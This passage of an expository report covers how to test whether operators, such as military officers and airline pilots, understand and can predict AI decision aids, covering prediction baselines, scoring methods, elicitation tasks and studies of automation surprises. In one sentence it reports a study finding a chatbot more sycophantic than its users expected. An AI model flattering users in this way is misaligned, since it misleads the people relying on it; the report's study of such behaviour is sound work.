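When the tester changes the inputs, the scores also depend largely on which changes the tester chooses. Hong and Roth gave their volunteers seven kinds of follow-up question. Four were made by altering the original question in a set way, and three were written freely by language models. The table shows how often the volunteers correctly predicted GPT-4's answer.

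| Kind of change | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity word changed, such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% |
| Background facts added | 76% | 82% |
| Key word replaced by a related one | 76% | 80% |
| Question written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Question written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Question written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Assumption in the question reversed | 36% | 40% |

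Accuracy varied by as much as 46 points with the kind of change made to the input, while the explanations changed it by at most six points. An examiner could therefore pass or fail the same group of officers by choosing different kinds of changes for the test.

The changes whose effects were easiest to predict were often trivial. When the follow-up question meant nearly the same as the original, volunteers assumed that GPT-4 would give the same answer, and they were usually right. On the river-crossing aid, replacing "low" with "shallow" in the water report would test little. Changes that look important but make no difference are more useful. Mayne and colleagues found that, without explanations, their predictor models wrongly predicted a new answer in 17% to 39% of the cases where the answer stayed the same. Officers may make the same mistake, because being asked about a change suggests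 that it matters.

Other changes produce cases that could not occur. Earlier researchers inserted random words into a text or let a language model rewrite it freely. When Mayne and colleagues applied one such method to breast cancer patients' records, it produced records that were medically inconsistent. A military equivalent would be a report that puts the same company at both crossings at once. The aid would still make a recommendation, but failing to predict it would not show that an officer lacked knowledge that matters in the field.

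Mayne and colleagues avoided this by taking both cases from real data. For most of their datasets, they started from one record and looked for another that differed in no more than two features. A tester could search the aid's past cases the same way, but rare events such as a destroyed bridge may not appear there. If they don't, an experienced planner would have to write those cases by hand.

They allowed two features to change at once because a test that changes one at a time can't show how features work together. In the river-crossing case, the aid recommends north, and it still does if the southern road closes or the enemy company withdraws. If the northern road closes, it recommends waiting. But if the company withdraws and the northern road closes, it recommends south. An officer who had learned only the effect of each change separately would probably expect it to recommend waiting.

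The original case is no longer a guide to the new one when the two differ in too many ways. Explanations helped less when Mayne and colleagues allowed up to five differences. The June experiment went further, since its "changed" input was another question about the same passage, which makes it closer to a forward test. Large changes can also bring in facts that the explanation does not cover. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a model explains its answer that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights. To predict whether the model would say that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, a person would need to know what weight it would give for a dollar bill.

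Even a well-chosen change may have no single right answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a language model can give different outputs for identical inputs, so one run doesn't reliably establish the correct answer. Mayne and colleagues ran two of their models many times and calculated that a perfect predictor, one that always gave the model's most common answer, would have removed 78% of the errors for one model and 91% for the other. No predictor could have avoided the rest. A tester should therefore run the aid several times on both versions of a case before using that case. If the recommendation varies, the tester can still include the question in the examination, with "it varies" as the correct answer.

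## Scoring predictions against guessing and the operator's own judgement

Suppose a commander takes a forward test on all 100 held-out river-crossing cases and predicts the aid's recommendation correctly in 78 of them. The aid recommends north in 60 of the cases, so someone who knew only that "north" was its most common answer could give that answer every time and score 60%, which is the guessing baseline.

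Cohen's kappa corrects a score for agreement expected by chance. Suppose the commander and the aid each answer "north" in 60 of 100 cases, "south" in 30 and "wait" in ten. If the commander's answers had nothing to do with the cases, both would say "north" in 36% of cases (0.6 × 0.6), "south" in 9% and "wait" in 1%.

> chance agreement = 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46
>
> kappa = (0.78 − 0.46) / (1 − 0.46) = 0.32 / 0.54 ≈ 0.59

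The commander's score is therefore 59% of the way from chance to perfect. A person who always answers "north" would agree with the aid in 60% of cases, the same rate expected by chance, and so would have a kappa of 0.

Kappa slightly overstates this commander's skill because its baseline is 46%, the expected score of a guesser who mixes the three answers. A guesser who wanted to pass would answer "north" every time and get 60%. Measured from 60%, the commander gained 18 of the 40 available points, or 45%. An examiner should use the higher baseline, since any candidate can reach it without studying.

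### What the commander would have decided anyway

A commander can also score well by predicting that the aid will recommend whatever he or she would have decided. The own-judgement baseline is the score a person would get this way. Suppose the tester has asked the commander for a decision in each of the 100 cases, and 75 of those decisions match the aid's recommendations. The commander could then have scored 75% without knowing anything about the aid.

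| Commander's own choice | Cases | Correct predictions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the aid's | 75 | 71 | 95% |
| Different from the aid's | 25 | 7 | 28% |
| All cases | 100 | 78 | 78% |

The 28% is the score that matters. Because it comes from only 25 cases, its 95% confidence interval is wide, running from about 14% to 48% (by Wilson's method, which suits small samples). That range includes the roughly 33% expected from picking one of the three answers at random. So a commander with an overall score of 78% may have no idea when the aid will depart from his or her own judgement.

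The 75 cases of agreement can't show whether an officer understands the aid, because an officer who simply assumes it will match his own judgement would give the same answers as one who understands it. Their answers differ only where the aid's recommendation differs from the officer's own judgement, which is also where a commander most needs to know why the aid recommends something else.

A random sample contains few cases where the officer and the system disagree, so the tester should over-sample them, for example by using 50 cases of agreement and 50 of disagreement. An officer who only gives his own decisions would then score 50%. The test still needs cases of agreement because, without them, an officer who knew how the tester chose the cases could rule out his own choice every time and guess between the other two answers, scoring about 50%.

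The tester should report the two accuracies separately. The officer's expected accuracy in the field is the average of the two, weighted by how often agreement and disagreement occur there. Here it is 0.75 × 95% + 0.25 × 28%, or 78% again.

The tester should collect officers' own decisions before they study the aid, because its recommendations might change their minds. A gap before the test would also help, since an officer who has just written down a decision may repeat it instead of predicting the aid's output. If everyone has to take the same test, the tester can use cases in which most officers of similar experience chose something other than the aid's recommendation.

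### Evidence that people answer for themselves

Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, showed people 89 photographs and asked which of two labels an image classifier had given each one. One label was always the true one. If the classifier had made a mistake, the other was its wrong answer. The classifier was right about only 30 of the photographs, so someone who always chose the true label would have predicted its answer 34% of the time. 41 participants who saw no explanations chose the true label 73% of the time.

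Another 46 participants saw heatmaps as well. Their predictions were about 14 percentage points more accurate when the classifier was wrong and about 3 points less accurate when it was right. The heatmaps helped where people's own judgement misled them, so a test of mostly correct outputs would not have shown the benefit.

Yang and colleagues think people expected the classifier to label the photographs as they would. But they didn't ask participants for their own labels, and a general belief that classifiers are accurate would have produced much the same answers.

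In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia could separate these explanations because their questions had no right answers. Participants made economic choices, such as how much risk to take, then earned a bonus for accurately predicting what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf. In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to the average human choice than to GPT-4o's. Participants who made different choices also predicted different choices by GPT-4o.

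The researchers describe a person's expectation with a formula:

> expected AI choice = *ρ* × own choice + (1 − *ρ*) × average human choice + *r* × (actual AI choice − average human choice)

*ρ* measures how far people project their own preferences onto the AI, and *r* measures how much they foresee of the difference between the AI's choices and the average person's. A perfect predictor has a *ρ* of 0 and an *r* of 1. Suppose people on average put $50 of $100 into a risky investment, the AI puts in $20, and you would put in $80. If your *ρ* and *r* are both 0.5, you expect the AI to invest 40 + 25 − 15, or $50, which is half your own amount plus half the average, minus half the $30 gap between the average and the AI.

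An officer can wrongly assume that the aid decides as they would, that it decides as most officers would, or both. The own-judgement baseline deals mainly with the first mistake. An officer with unusual views might realize that the aid doesn't share them but still assume that it decides as most officers would. The tester should therefore also calculate the score from predicting the most common choice among comparable officers in each case.

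He, Shorrer and Xia found no evidence that people with more experience of generative AI predicted its choices better, or that they projected their own choices onto it much less. An operator's hours of experience with an AI aid are therefore a doubtful substitute for testing whether the operator can predict its outputs.

### AI stand-ins take the same shortcut

Language models that stand in for people in prediction tests can also give their own answer instead of predicting the system's. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues had four language models predict the outputs of text classifiers on six datasets, including film reviews, news stories and short biographies labelled by occupation. The researchers chose the texts to make each classifier right on half of them, so a language model that always gave the true label would score 0.5.

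In one condition, the stand-ins received only a description of the task and the names of the possible labels, with no explanations or examples of the classifier's outputs. They still scored above 0.7 on several datasets. The classifier was wrong on half of the items, so matching every correct output would contribute only 0.5. To gain the other 0.2, the stand-ins must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes.

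Nothing the stand-in had received described those mistakes. The most likely explanation is that language models tend to misread the same texts, so the stand-in made many of the same mistakes when it classified the texts itself.

Balancing a test by whether the system was right has a weakness, because an officer who learned the same doctrine as the aid's designers might share some of the aid's errors and would then predict them without knowing anything about the aid. Balancing by the officer's own choices avoids this.

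On one set of film reviews, four stand-ins were told only the task and the label names. All four chose the true label more than 90% of the time, but they matched the classifier on only about half of the reviews, no better than guessing between its two labels, because they were judging the reviews rather than predicting the classifier's output.

Explanations had little effect on scores. The most helpful kind generally added one to three percentage points for three of the four stand-ins, while explanations lowered the fourth's scores. Explanations with different content could also lead to the same average score. In a test with biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method associated "dentist" with words such as "dentistry" and "teeth", and another associated "scholarship" and "professor" with *not* being a dentist. The average score was 0.712 with either method.

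Stand-ins generally scored lower when told to reproduce the classifier's output even where they disagreed with it. Explanations made the clearest difference on texts labelled with easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where stand-ins could not work out the answer on their own.

An earlier version of the method tried to block the shortcut by replacing the label names with codes such as "Class_0". A stand-in that recognizes a surgeon's biography then can't match it to a code from the label names alone. But an explanation can reveal which code means "surgeon", a flaw called label leakage. Poché and colleagues demonstrated it with a deliberately useless explanation that just named the class, pairing "Class_0" with the word "surgeon".

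With the names hidden, this explanation scored about 0.02 higher than the best real method and 0.14 higher than no explanation. With the names visible, it made almost no difference. It gave the stand-in only the meanings of the codes and no information about how the classifier behaved.

The same thing could happen in an officers' test. A tester might rename the river-crossing options "Plan 1", "Plan 2" and "Plan 3" so that officers can't rely on their own judgement. But if the training notes mention that Plan 1 uses the northern road, officers can go back to choosing the plan they would prefer.

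Poché and colleagues recommend over-sampling the system's errors and including a leaky explanation as a baseline for real methods to beat. They also recommend using several stand-ins, preferably the more capable ones, and reporting each one's results separately. Researchers should repeat the tests enough times to get stable scores, report effect sizes, and use tasks that are new or difficult enough that a stand-in can't solve them from its training.

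The experiments included no people, so they don't show that officers would ignore explanations. Colin and colleagues' heatmaps, for example, greatly improved people's predictions of the husky classifier. The stand-in models were also small by 2026 standards, with no more than 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and larger ones might do better. They answered without step-by-step reasoning, on tasks that were probably in their training data.

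The condition with no information about the classifier is still worth copying. Before training, a tester could tell officers only what the aid does and which three recommendations it can make, then ask them to predict its recommendations for a set of cases. After training, they would do the same for a second set of similar difficulty. The first score would show how well they could predict the recommendations without studying the aid.

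Some researchers still use stand-ins. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses them on the ground that their scores correlate with people's evaluations of how useful an explanation is. Such a correlation can hold on average even if the stand-in and the person often make different predictions, as they did in Hong and Roth's experiment.

### When there are many possible outputs

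Right-or-wrong scoring works when the aid has three possible recommendations. But suppose a more detailed aid chooses among 36 crossing points and picks point 14. One officer predicts point 15, which the aid rated almost as highly, and another predicts point 3, which it rated near the bottom. Both get zero, although the first officer's prediction was much closer.

Prediction scores can't separate people who understand a system from people who don't when nearly everyone is wrong or nearly everyone is right. *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* (Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues, 2024) reports this problem in a version of noughts and crosses played on 36 squares, where a player needed four in a row to win. The 86 participants watched an AI player and predicted its next move on four occasions. Ten were right the first time, three the second, three the third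 and 80 the fourth. Blind guessing would have produced two or three correct answers each time.

The AI gave every square a value, its estimated chance of winning minus its estimated chance of losing. Koujalgi and colleagues used these values to give partial credit in four ways:

- *Loss in value* is the value of the AI's chosen square minus the value of the square the person predicted.
- *Loss in rank* is the number of places between those two squares when the AI's values are put in order.
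- *Discretized loss in rank* turns the places into grades. A prediction among the AI's top four squares earned an A, the next four a B, and anything below sixteenth place an F.
- *Modified rank-biased overlap* compares the AI's ranking of the squares with a ranking by how many people in a group predicted each one. It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical lists, and the top places count most.

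Two wrong predictions can score the same by rank but differently by value. Before the first prediction, the AI valued its best square at 0.2118 and its second-best at 0.2009. Before the second, the values were 0.2438 and 0.2011. Someone who predicted the second-best square was off by one rank both times, but the loss in value was about 0.011 the first time and 0.043 the second. The first mistake was more forgivable because the two squares were much closer in value.

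An existing version of rank-biased overlap gave a lower score to a group in which everyone was right (0.57) than to a group in which some people were wrong (0.65). The researchers modified the formula to fix this. The modified formula still scores groups, so an examiner could use it on a single officer only by asking the officer to rank several options.

Partial credit added little to the results. Right-or-wrong scoring showed no significant difference between groups of participants who had seen different combinations of explanations. Loss in rank showed one, on the first prediction, where people who had seen one particular pair of explanations were off by 15 places on average, compared with 5 to 11 in the other groups. Because there were several predictions and measures, this single significant result could be chance. The new measures showed nothing significant in older data from 124 people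 who predicted which of four actions a system would take.

Koujalgi and colleagues say it is unclear whether their measures are good enough. They point out that some clustering is real and that no formula can separate people who all gave the same answer. Their method also needs a system that assigns a value to each option. If the system returns only its choice, the tester could group similar outputs by hand, for example by treating all crossing points on the same road as one answer.

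In *Loss in Value*, Hamid, Dodge and colleagues applied that measure to 69 people who made 17 predictions in a similar game. Half saw the original explanations and half saw redesigned ones. On a plot of the scores, right-or-wrong marking showed a noticeable difference between the two groups on only one prediction, while loss in value showed differences on six.

Participants' written comments suggested a cause. The redesigned version listed the AI's five highest-rated options for its previous move. The list helped on three of the six predictions, where the game was continuing as before. On the other three, the latest move had changed the game, and people who relied on the outdated list did worse.

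Hamid and colleagues also surveyed how participants approached problems. One group tended to have traits such as avoiding risk with technology, doubting their ability to use it, and gathering information thoroughly before acting. On one prediction, the redesigned explanations made this group's answers less accurate, while everyone else did well with either version. Right-or-wrong scoring hid half of the differences the researchers saw within each group. But they judged most of these differences by eye, and dividing 69 people by version and problem-solving style leaves small groups. The results are a good reason to look at individual scores, but weak evidence about particular kinds of people.

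Partial credit also has a drawback for military use, because it depends on how the aid rates each option. If the aid rates north at 0.62 and south at 0.60, an officer who predicts south loses only 0.02, even though the force would end up at a different crossing. A tester should give partial credit only where a near miss would also be a small mistake in the field.

If the output is a quantity, such as expected losses, correlation can also mislead because it doesn't detect predictions that are consistently too high or too low. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), people wrote instructions for a chatbot and predicted how strongly it would show various traits. Their predictions correlated positively with the measured levels for all 15 traits that the researchers could analyse. Yet participants tended to overestimate desirable traits, and they underestimated how sycophantic the chatbot would be. An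 officer whose predictions were always half of an aid's actual loss forecasts would have a perfect correlation and be wrong every time. The tester should therefore also measure the size and direction of the errors.

### Adding confidence

An officer who is unsure what the aid will recommend can check before relying on it, but one who is confidently wrong probably won't. The tester can measure this difference by asking the officer to give each option a probability and calculating a Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier devised for weather forecasts. The tester subtracts 1 from the probability given to the option the aid chose, squares the result, and adds the squares of the other probabilities. The score runs from 0, for complete confidence in the option the aid chose, to 2, for complete confidence in a different one.

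Take the earlier forward item with the nine-hour-old enemy report, where the aid recommended south. One officer gives north 70%, south 20% and waiting 10%:

> (0.7 − 0)² + (0.2 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.49 + 0.64 + 0.01 = 1.14

A second officer suspects that the aid might ignore the report's age, and gives north 50%, south 45% and waiting 5%. This officer scores 0.25 + 0.3025 + 0.0025, or about 0.56. Right-or-wrong scoring would give both officers zero because both thought north most likely, but the second came much closer to spotting the problem.

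Exaggerating confidence makes the expected score worse, which here means higher. If the first officer reports honest probabilities, the expected score on items like this one is 0.46. Claiming to be certain of north would raise it to 0.60, because there is a 30% chance of scoring 2.

Brier scores need baselines too. Someone who knew only how often the aid gives each recommendation could answer 60%, 30% and 10% every time, and would average 0.54 over the 100 cases. The commander whose own choice matches the aid's in 75 cases could average about 0.41 without studying the aid, by always giving that choice 75% and the other two 12.5% each. The commander would therefore have to score below 0.41 to show any knowledge of the aid.

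## Asking operators to describe and explain the system

A Brier score can show that an officer was 70% sure of the wrong crossing, but not what the officer believed about the aid. He may have thought it discounts old enemy reports or always picks the faster road, and each mistake requires different training. Elicitation, the second way to measure understanding, can reveal such beliefs, which a grader can then compare with a correct account of the system.

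Researchers usually have people describe and explain a system in structured interviews or by answering questions during another task, according to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review. The review counts knowledge of a system's limits as part of a good mental model, so a tester should ask about failures as well as normal operation.

### Five kinds of task

Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Measures for explainable AI*, list eleven elicitation methods, of which five would suit an officers' examination.

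In a retrospection task, the operator explains something the system has already done. The tester might replay a case in which the aid recommended south and ask the officer which reports led to that recommendation. The grader checks the officer's reasons against the ones that produced the recommendation. This can produce a lot of detail, but transcripts take a long time to analyse, and the results depend on the interviewer's skill. The officer also knows the outcome and can make up a reason to fit it.

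An operator who explains things badly in words may do better drawing a diagram, with boxes for things such as "road report" and labelled arrows showing how one affects another. The grader turns each arrow into a sentence and checks whether it is true. Diagrams take time to draw, and *Measures for explainable AI* cites a 2002 study by St-Cyr and Burns in which better diagrams were not associated with better predictions.

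Self-explanation, or teach-back, depends most on verbal skill. The officer explains the aid as if to a successor, and the grader compares the explanation with an expert's. A person can understand a system without being able to put it into words, which may be why some of the people who predicted best in Baer and colleagues' study never named the pattern the simulated AI used. Schrills and Franke (2020), in *How to Answer Why*, point out that people typically form mental models from what they observe while using a system. An officer fresh from a course might therefore recite the instructor's account and then go back to acting on a different one.

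ShadowBox Lite is a quicker task that requires less writing. The operator reads someone else's explanation, lists what is right and wrong with it, and compares the list with an expert's. This may leave much of the operator's mental model unexplored.

The last method combines prediction with stated reasons. *Measures for explainable AI* recommends asking people who make a prediction how confident they are and why they expect that result. For example, on the forward item with the nine-hour-old enemy report, one officer might answer "south" because the enemy is in the north, and another because the aid treats every enemy report as current. Both predictions are correct, but only the second officer has shown knowledge of the aid's weakness. However, as with any description, someone has to read and classify the reasons.

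All five methods capture only what people can express. *Understanding Mental Models of AI through Player-AI Interaction* (2021) argues that the moves people make in a game, as well as what they consciously report, reveal how they think an AI works. A tester could watch which reports an officer checks before accepting a recommendation. An officer who says the aid ignores the age of reports, but never checks their dates, may not be using what he knows.

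### Marking a description

*Measures for explainable AI* suggests marking a description by breaking it into propositions, which are simple statements about how one thing relates to another. An expert's explanation of a car's cruise control, for example, contains six, including "control unit calculates car speed". The grader then works out what share of the propositions appear in both the operator's description and the expert's.

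Suppose the tester's account of the river-crossing aid contains six statements:

1. It uses water levels, road reports and enemy reports.
2. It counts a road as open if the status line says "open".
3. It treats every enemy report as current.
4. It avoids a crossing if the road to it counts as closed.
5. It avoids a crossing with the enemy nearby.
6. If it has to avoid both crossings, it recommends waiting.

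An officer writes:

> It looks at the water, the roads and the enemy. It won't send us where the enemy is or down a road our vehicles can't use. It gives less weight to old reports. If neither crossing is any good, it tells us to wait.

Three of the officer's five statements match the tester's account, and the one about old reports contradicts it. The statement about unusable roads is harder to mark. A lenient grader would match it to number 4, but a strict one would reject it, because the aid did recommend the road with the destroyed bridge. The officer therefore covered 50% of the tester's account under strict grading or 67% under lenient grading, and 60% or 80% of his statements are true, respectively.

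The officer left out numbers 2 and 3, the two facts behind the aid's bad recommendations. A simple count gives them no more weight than the fact that the aid uses water levels. A tester could weight them more heavily, or fail anyone who leaves them out. But an omission is hard to interpret, because the officer may not know the fact or may have thought it too obvious to mention.

### Descriptions and predictions of a game-playing agent

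Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, collected descriptions and predictions from the same 124 people. None of them was studying computer science or had taken an AI course. They watched an agent, a program that had learned by trial and error to play a simple war game. The agent controlled a tank, and at each of 14 decision points it attacked one object on a map divided into four quarters. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points for damage to itself or its allies.

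Before each attack, participants clicked on the object they expected the agent to choose and wrote down why. Then they saw what the agent chose. One group also saw heatmaps of what had influenced the agent, another saw bars showing the points it expected from each possible attack, a third saw both and a fourth saw neither. At the end, everyone described the steps in the agent's method.

Anderson and colleagues marked the descriptions for four ideas, each worth 25%: the agent acts consistently, tries to maximize its score, attacks enemies rather than friends, and prefers large, healthy targets. They added small bonuses for finer points and made small deductions for misconceptions. Two researchers separately marked a fifth of the answers and reached 90.2% agreement, then one of them marked the rest.

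Close agreement means that the graders applied the scheme in the same way, but the scheme may have been too generous. Anyone who knew the rules of the game could have guessed that the agent would attack enemies and try to score points. Descriptions need an equivalent of the own-judgement baseline, which a tester could get by asking people to describe the system before they see it at work. Among people who saw no explanations or only heatmaps, experience of gaming or engineering also seems to have raised the marks for descriptions, but it made little difference to predictions.

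People who saw both kinds of explanation described the agent significantly better than people who saw neither, but they did not predict its decisions better overall. At three of the 14 decisions, the group with both explanations predicted least accurately of the four groups, and the group with neither predicted most accurately. At four others, no group did better than the 25% expected from random guessing. Descriptions and predictions agreed best at the three decisions where the map contained an enemy tank, which the agent ignored unless it was the only enemy. People who had seen the bars, with or without heatmaps, predicted these decisions more accurately than the rest did, though at two of the three they still did no better than guessing. They also tended to give better descriptions.

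These group averages show that an explanation can improve one score while lowering the other, so an examiner who used only descriptions might approve a training course that made officers worse at predicting what the aid would do. The averages don't show whether the people who described the agent best also predicted it best.

Anderson and colleagues think the group with both explanations had too much information to process. At one of the three decisions, a member of that group tried to weigh the agent's health, the status of each object and the health of the enemies, and predicted wrongly. Someone who had seen no explanations picked the enemy with the lowest health and was right. Yet under the marking scheme, participants earned credit for saying that the agent generally prefers healthier targets. That participant's reasoning worked on that map but would have failed on many others, and the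 tester could learn this only by asking for the reasoning.

Conversely, *Measures for explainable AI* cites work from 1988 in which people could control a simulated industrial process well despite a limited or even incorrect understanding of it. The paper therefore recommends using more than one method.

### What airline pilots knew about their automation

The participants in Anderson and colleagues' study spent about two hours with the agent. Airline pilots are licensed and may work with the same automation for years, and researchers have tested their understanding of it in some detail.

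Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, studied the flight management system, a set of computers that can steer an airliner along a programmed route and control its height and speed. It has modes, which are settings that determine what the automation is meant to do. Twenty pilots flew a 60-minute simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a Boeing 737-300. Fourteen had already flown the aircraft for an airline, and six were finishing their training on it.

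An instructor acted as co-pilot and air traffic controller while an observer recorded what each pilot did. The flight included three kinds of probe. Some were routine tasks, such as changing the route. Others tested whether pilots knew how the system works, for example by cutting off a guidance signal during the descent. The rest tested whether they knew which mode was active and what would come next. The researchers asked most of their questions in quiet moments during the flight, because questions asked out of context would have tested recall more than the ability to use knowledge.

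Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had trouble with any given routine task, but more than 14 showed gaps on each of seven other probes. Just before take-off, the researchers asked the pilots how they would abort at 40 knots. At that speed the autothrottle, which controls engine power, is still pushing the engines towards take-off power. If a pilot pulls the thrust levers back without disconnecting the autothrottle, the levers move forward again. Sixteen pilots did not mention disconnecting it.

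When the researchers asked those 16 directly whether they would disconnect the autothrottle, three realized that they had forgotten it. Sarter and Woods call this inert knowledge, meaning facts that people can state but don't apply when they need them. Their recall after the prompt also shows how much a follow-up question can help a candidate. Of the four pilots who mentioned the step, one thought it was just standard procedure and didn't know what would happen without it. A test that asked him only what to do would have missed this gap.

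Only one pilot predicted the full sequence of mode indications during take-off. Seven knew no way to cancel the automatic approach mode once the aircraft had locked on to the runway's guidance signals, which they might need to do if a controller ordered a sudden turn to avoid a collision. Experienced pilots did much better than the trainees on only three tasks. The results show that pilots who are competent at routine flying can still have large gaps in their knowledge of the system. But there were only twenty volunteers, and Sarter and Woods chose events that they already suspected would cause trouble, so we can't infer from the results how often pilots make mistakes on ordinary flights.

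An automation surprise occurs when a crew expects the automation to do one thing and it does another. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe gave each of 202 airline pilots written descriptions of three such events, from a set of five, and asked what had caused them. The automation was working properly in all five events, and 178 of the questionnaires were usable.

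The researchers marked an explanation "complete" if it traced how the conditions led the automation to behave as it did, and "correct" if it named an accurate cause without tracing the steps. They didn't count answers that only suggested a fix or that ignored the stated conditions. Pilots could give several explanations, and the table shows the share of pilots who gave only complete or correct explanations, a mixture, or none.

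| What the aircraft did | All acceptable | Some acceptable | None acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overshot the radio beam aligned with the runway after a sharp turn | 83% | 8% | 9% |
| Kept climbing after the pilot selected a lower altitude | 49% | 9% | 42% |
| Flew straight ahead after take-off when the pilot had selected a turn | 48% | 20% | 32% |
| Failed to join the approach to a newly assigned runway | 29% | 12% | 58% |
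| Missed the height restrictions on a programmed descent | 21% | 18% | 61% |

(The paper's abstract gives a range of 19% to 86%, but these appear to be numbers of pilots that the authors mistook for percentages.)

Nearly everyone could explain the overshot beam because a pilot flying by hand would face the same problem. An aircraft that approaches the beam too fast and at too sharp an angle can't turn in time. But the missed height restrictions depended on flight computer calculations that pilots don't see. Pilots seem to have explained the automation best where it resembled their own flying, much as officers predict an aid best when its outputs match their own judgments.

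How well pilots did was not related to their rank, years of flying, flight hours or source of automation training, and experience with automation had no significant effect. Captains averaged about 10,900 flight hours and first officers about 2,400, so the sample had plenty of variation in which to find an effect. Some errors may have come from unfamiliar equipment, since the instructions told pilots to answer even if an event didn't apply to their present aircraft. Mauro and colleagues also give no figure for how well graders agreed. Still, the results strengthen the suggestion from He, Shorrer and Xia's findings that experience should not be accepted in place of a test.

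### Forecasting where mental models will be wrong

A tester who knew in advance where people's mental models go wrong could aim questions at those points. Javaux (1998), in *Explaining Sarter & Woods' Classical Results*, tried to find those points for the Boeing 737 by writing down the 44 rules that govern when four of its autopilot modes switch on, switch off or become ready to switch on.

He first calculated how many conditions a pilot would have to check, on average, to apply each rule. This average identified some rules that pilots find difficult, but couldn't predict the mistakes they would make. He then proposed two ways in which people simplify rules in memory.

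People tend to forget conditions that are nearly always met. On the 737, pressing a button makes the aircraft hold its current height, unless it is already following the guidance beam down to the runway. Pilots rarely need the button at that stage, so some forget the exception. Javaux describes pilots pressing it repeatedly to no effect.

People also apply rules to cases that look similar but work differently. In several modes, the autopilot levels off as it nears the chosen altitude. After an abandoned landing, it does so only if two further conditions are met. They usually are, and some pilots assume the ordinary rule applies. If either condition is not met, the aircraft keeps climbing.

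Javaux called his results preliminary. Many of the difficulties he explained were already known, and he relied on instructors' estimates of how often pilots encounter each condition. But he also predicted some difficulties that nobody had reported to him, and instructors at the airline Sabena later confirmed them.

A tester could have used the same reasoning to pick out the status line in the river-crossing aid. The status line is accurate nearly all the time, so an officer who once knew that the aid reads only that line will probably come to misremember it as checking whether the road is open. A tester could list the conditions that almost never fail and write a question about each.

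### Finding a correct account to mark against

Writing the answer key was hard even for an autopilot. Javaux found the operations manual incomplete and wrong in places, and needed the maintenance manual, several interviews and time in a simulator to complete the list of the autopilot's rules. A system that learned from examples has no such list of rules to use as an answer key.

Developers may still believe they know what drives such a system. JED's *FTCN Replay* (2025), a magazine account of a podcast interview, describes RELAX, a project to explain the decisions of AI agents to military users. Jeff Druce of Charles River Analytics said his team built scenarios in which an agent did well in some situations and badly in others. The team asked users what drove the agent's decisions and compared their answers with the drivers it already knew. Users who received explanations described the drivers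 more accurately, used the agent more appropriately and trusted it more, and all three differences were statistically significant.

The account doesn't give the number of users or their scores, so the users' improved descriptions may still have been poor. It also isn't clearly good for users to place more trust in an agent that sometimes performs badly.

Developers can also be wrong about what their system has learned. Anderson and colleagues took their four ideas from what the designers wanted the agent to do. When they examined the trained agent, they found that it also predicted it would lose points for attacking its friends, even when it was about to attack an enemy. This prediction was left over from training, when the agent had sometimes attacked at random. Only eight participants noticed this "paranoia", and all eight had seen the bars.

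A tester should therefore check each statement in the answer key by running the system. To check a statement that the river-crossing aid ignores the age of enemy reports, the tester can change the dates on a set of reports and see whether any recommendation changes.

Checking becomes harder with systems that write text or carry out tasks for the user. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, point out that these systems are opaque, adapt over time and increasingly act on people's behalf across files, applications and the web. Their paper, from September 2026, proposes a workshop and reports no results. They also point out that researchers use interviews, drawings, rating scales and prediction tests as if they all measured the same thing. The results are hard to compare because each method assumes something different about what a mental model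 is.

The proposal describes a dangerous misconception, that an AI coding agent can't read the files listed in .gitignore. Programmers use this document to keep files out of a project's shared history. Someone with this misconception may let the agent send passwords or other sensitive data to an outside company, but might still predict the agent's code accurately. A tester would have to ask what the agent can read and where it sends what it reads to discover the mistake. A commander whose aid can search files or send messages would need to answer the same questions.

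### The illusion of explanatory depth

People tend to overrate how well they understand complex systems, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. This is one reason to distrust questionnaires. *Measures for explainable AI* cites several studies in which asking people to put their understanding into words corrected the overestimate.

Studies of pilots also suggest that operators overestimate how well they understand a system. Only eight of the pilots in Mauro and colleagues' study said they knew little about aircraft automation, yet most of the pilots asked about the missed height restrictions couldn't give a single acceptable explanation. In simulator flights, Sarter and Woods found more gaps in pilots' knowledge, and more serious ones, than they had expected from earlier surveys of pilots' own opinions. One participant said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know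 this." The comparison with the surveys is only suggestive, though, because the surveys and the simulator flights involved different pilots.

A tester can use the effect by asking officers to rate their understanding of the aid, explain how it works, and then rate themselves again. A lower second rating suggests that the first was too confident. Officers should make any predictions before this exercise, because explaining a system also helps people learn about it and could raise their prediction scores.

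Some people will explain the system badly and remain just as confident. *Measures for explainable AI* describes "knowledge shields", arguments that let learners hold on to an oversimplified idea when something contradicts it. For example, an officer who believes the aid checks whether roads are passable might learn that it recommended the road with the destroyed bridge, and decide that the engineer must have filled in the form wrongly.

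## Which decision aids people can predict

Training can correct an officer's mistaken beliefs about an aid, but some aids are much harder to predict than others. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) argue that an algorithm's predictability depends less on its complexity than on the concept behind it. They claim that people can predict an algorithm if and only if its concept is available, compact and aligned with their own.

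A concept is available if it comes easily to mind in the setting. People looking at social media posts think of popularity but not the number of commas. A concept is compact if a person can hold it as a single idea, and whether they can depends on their expertise. A doctor may recognize one disorder where a patient sees a list of unrelated symptoms. A concept is aligned if the person and the algorithm apply it in the same way, so a ranking by humour is not aligned for anyone who finds different things funny.

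### The feed-ranking experiment

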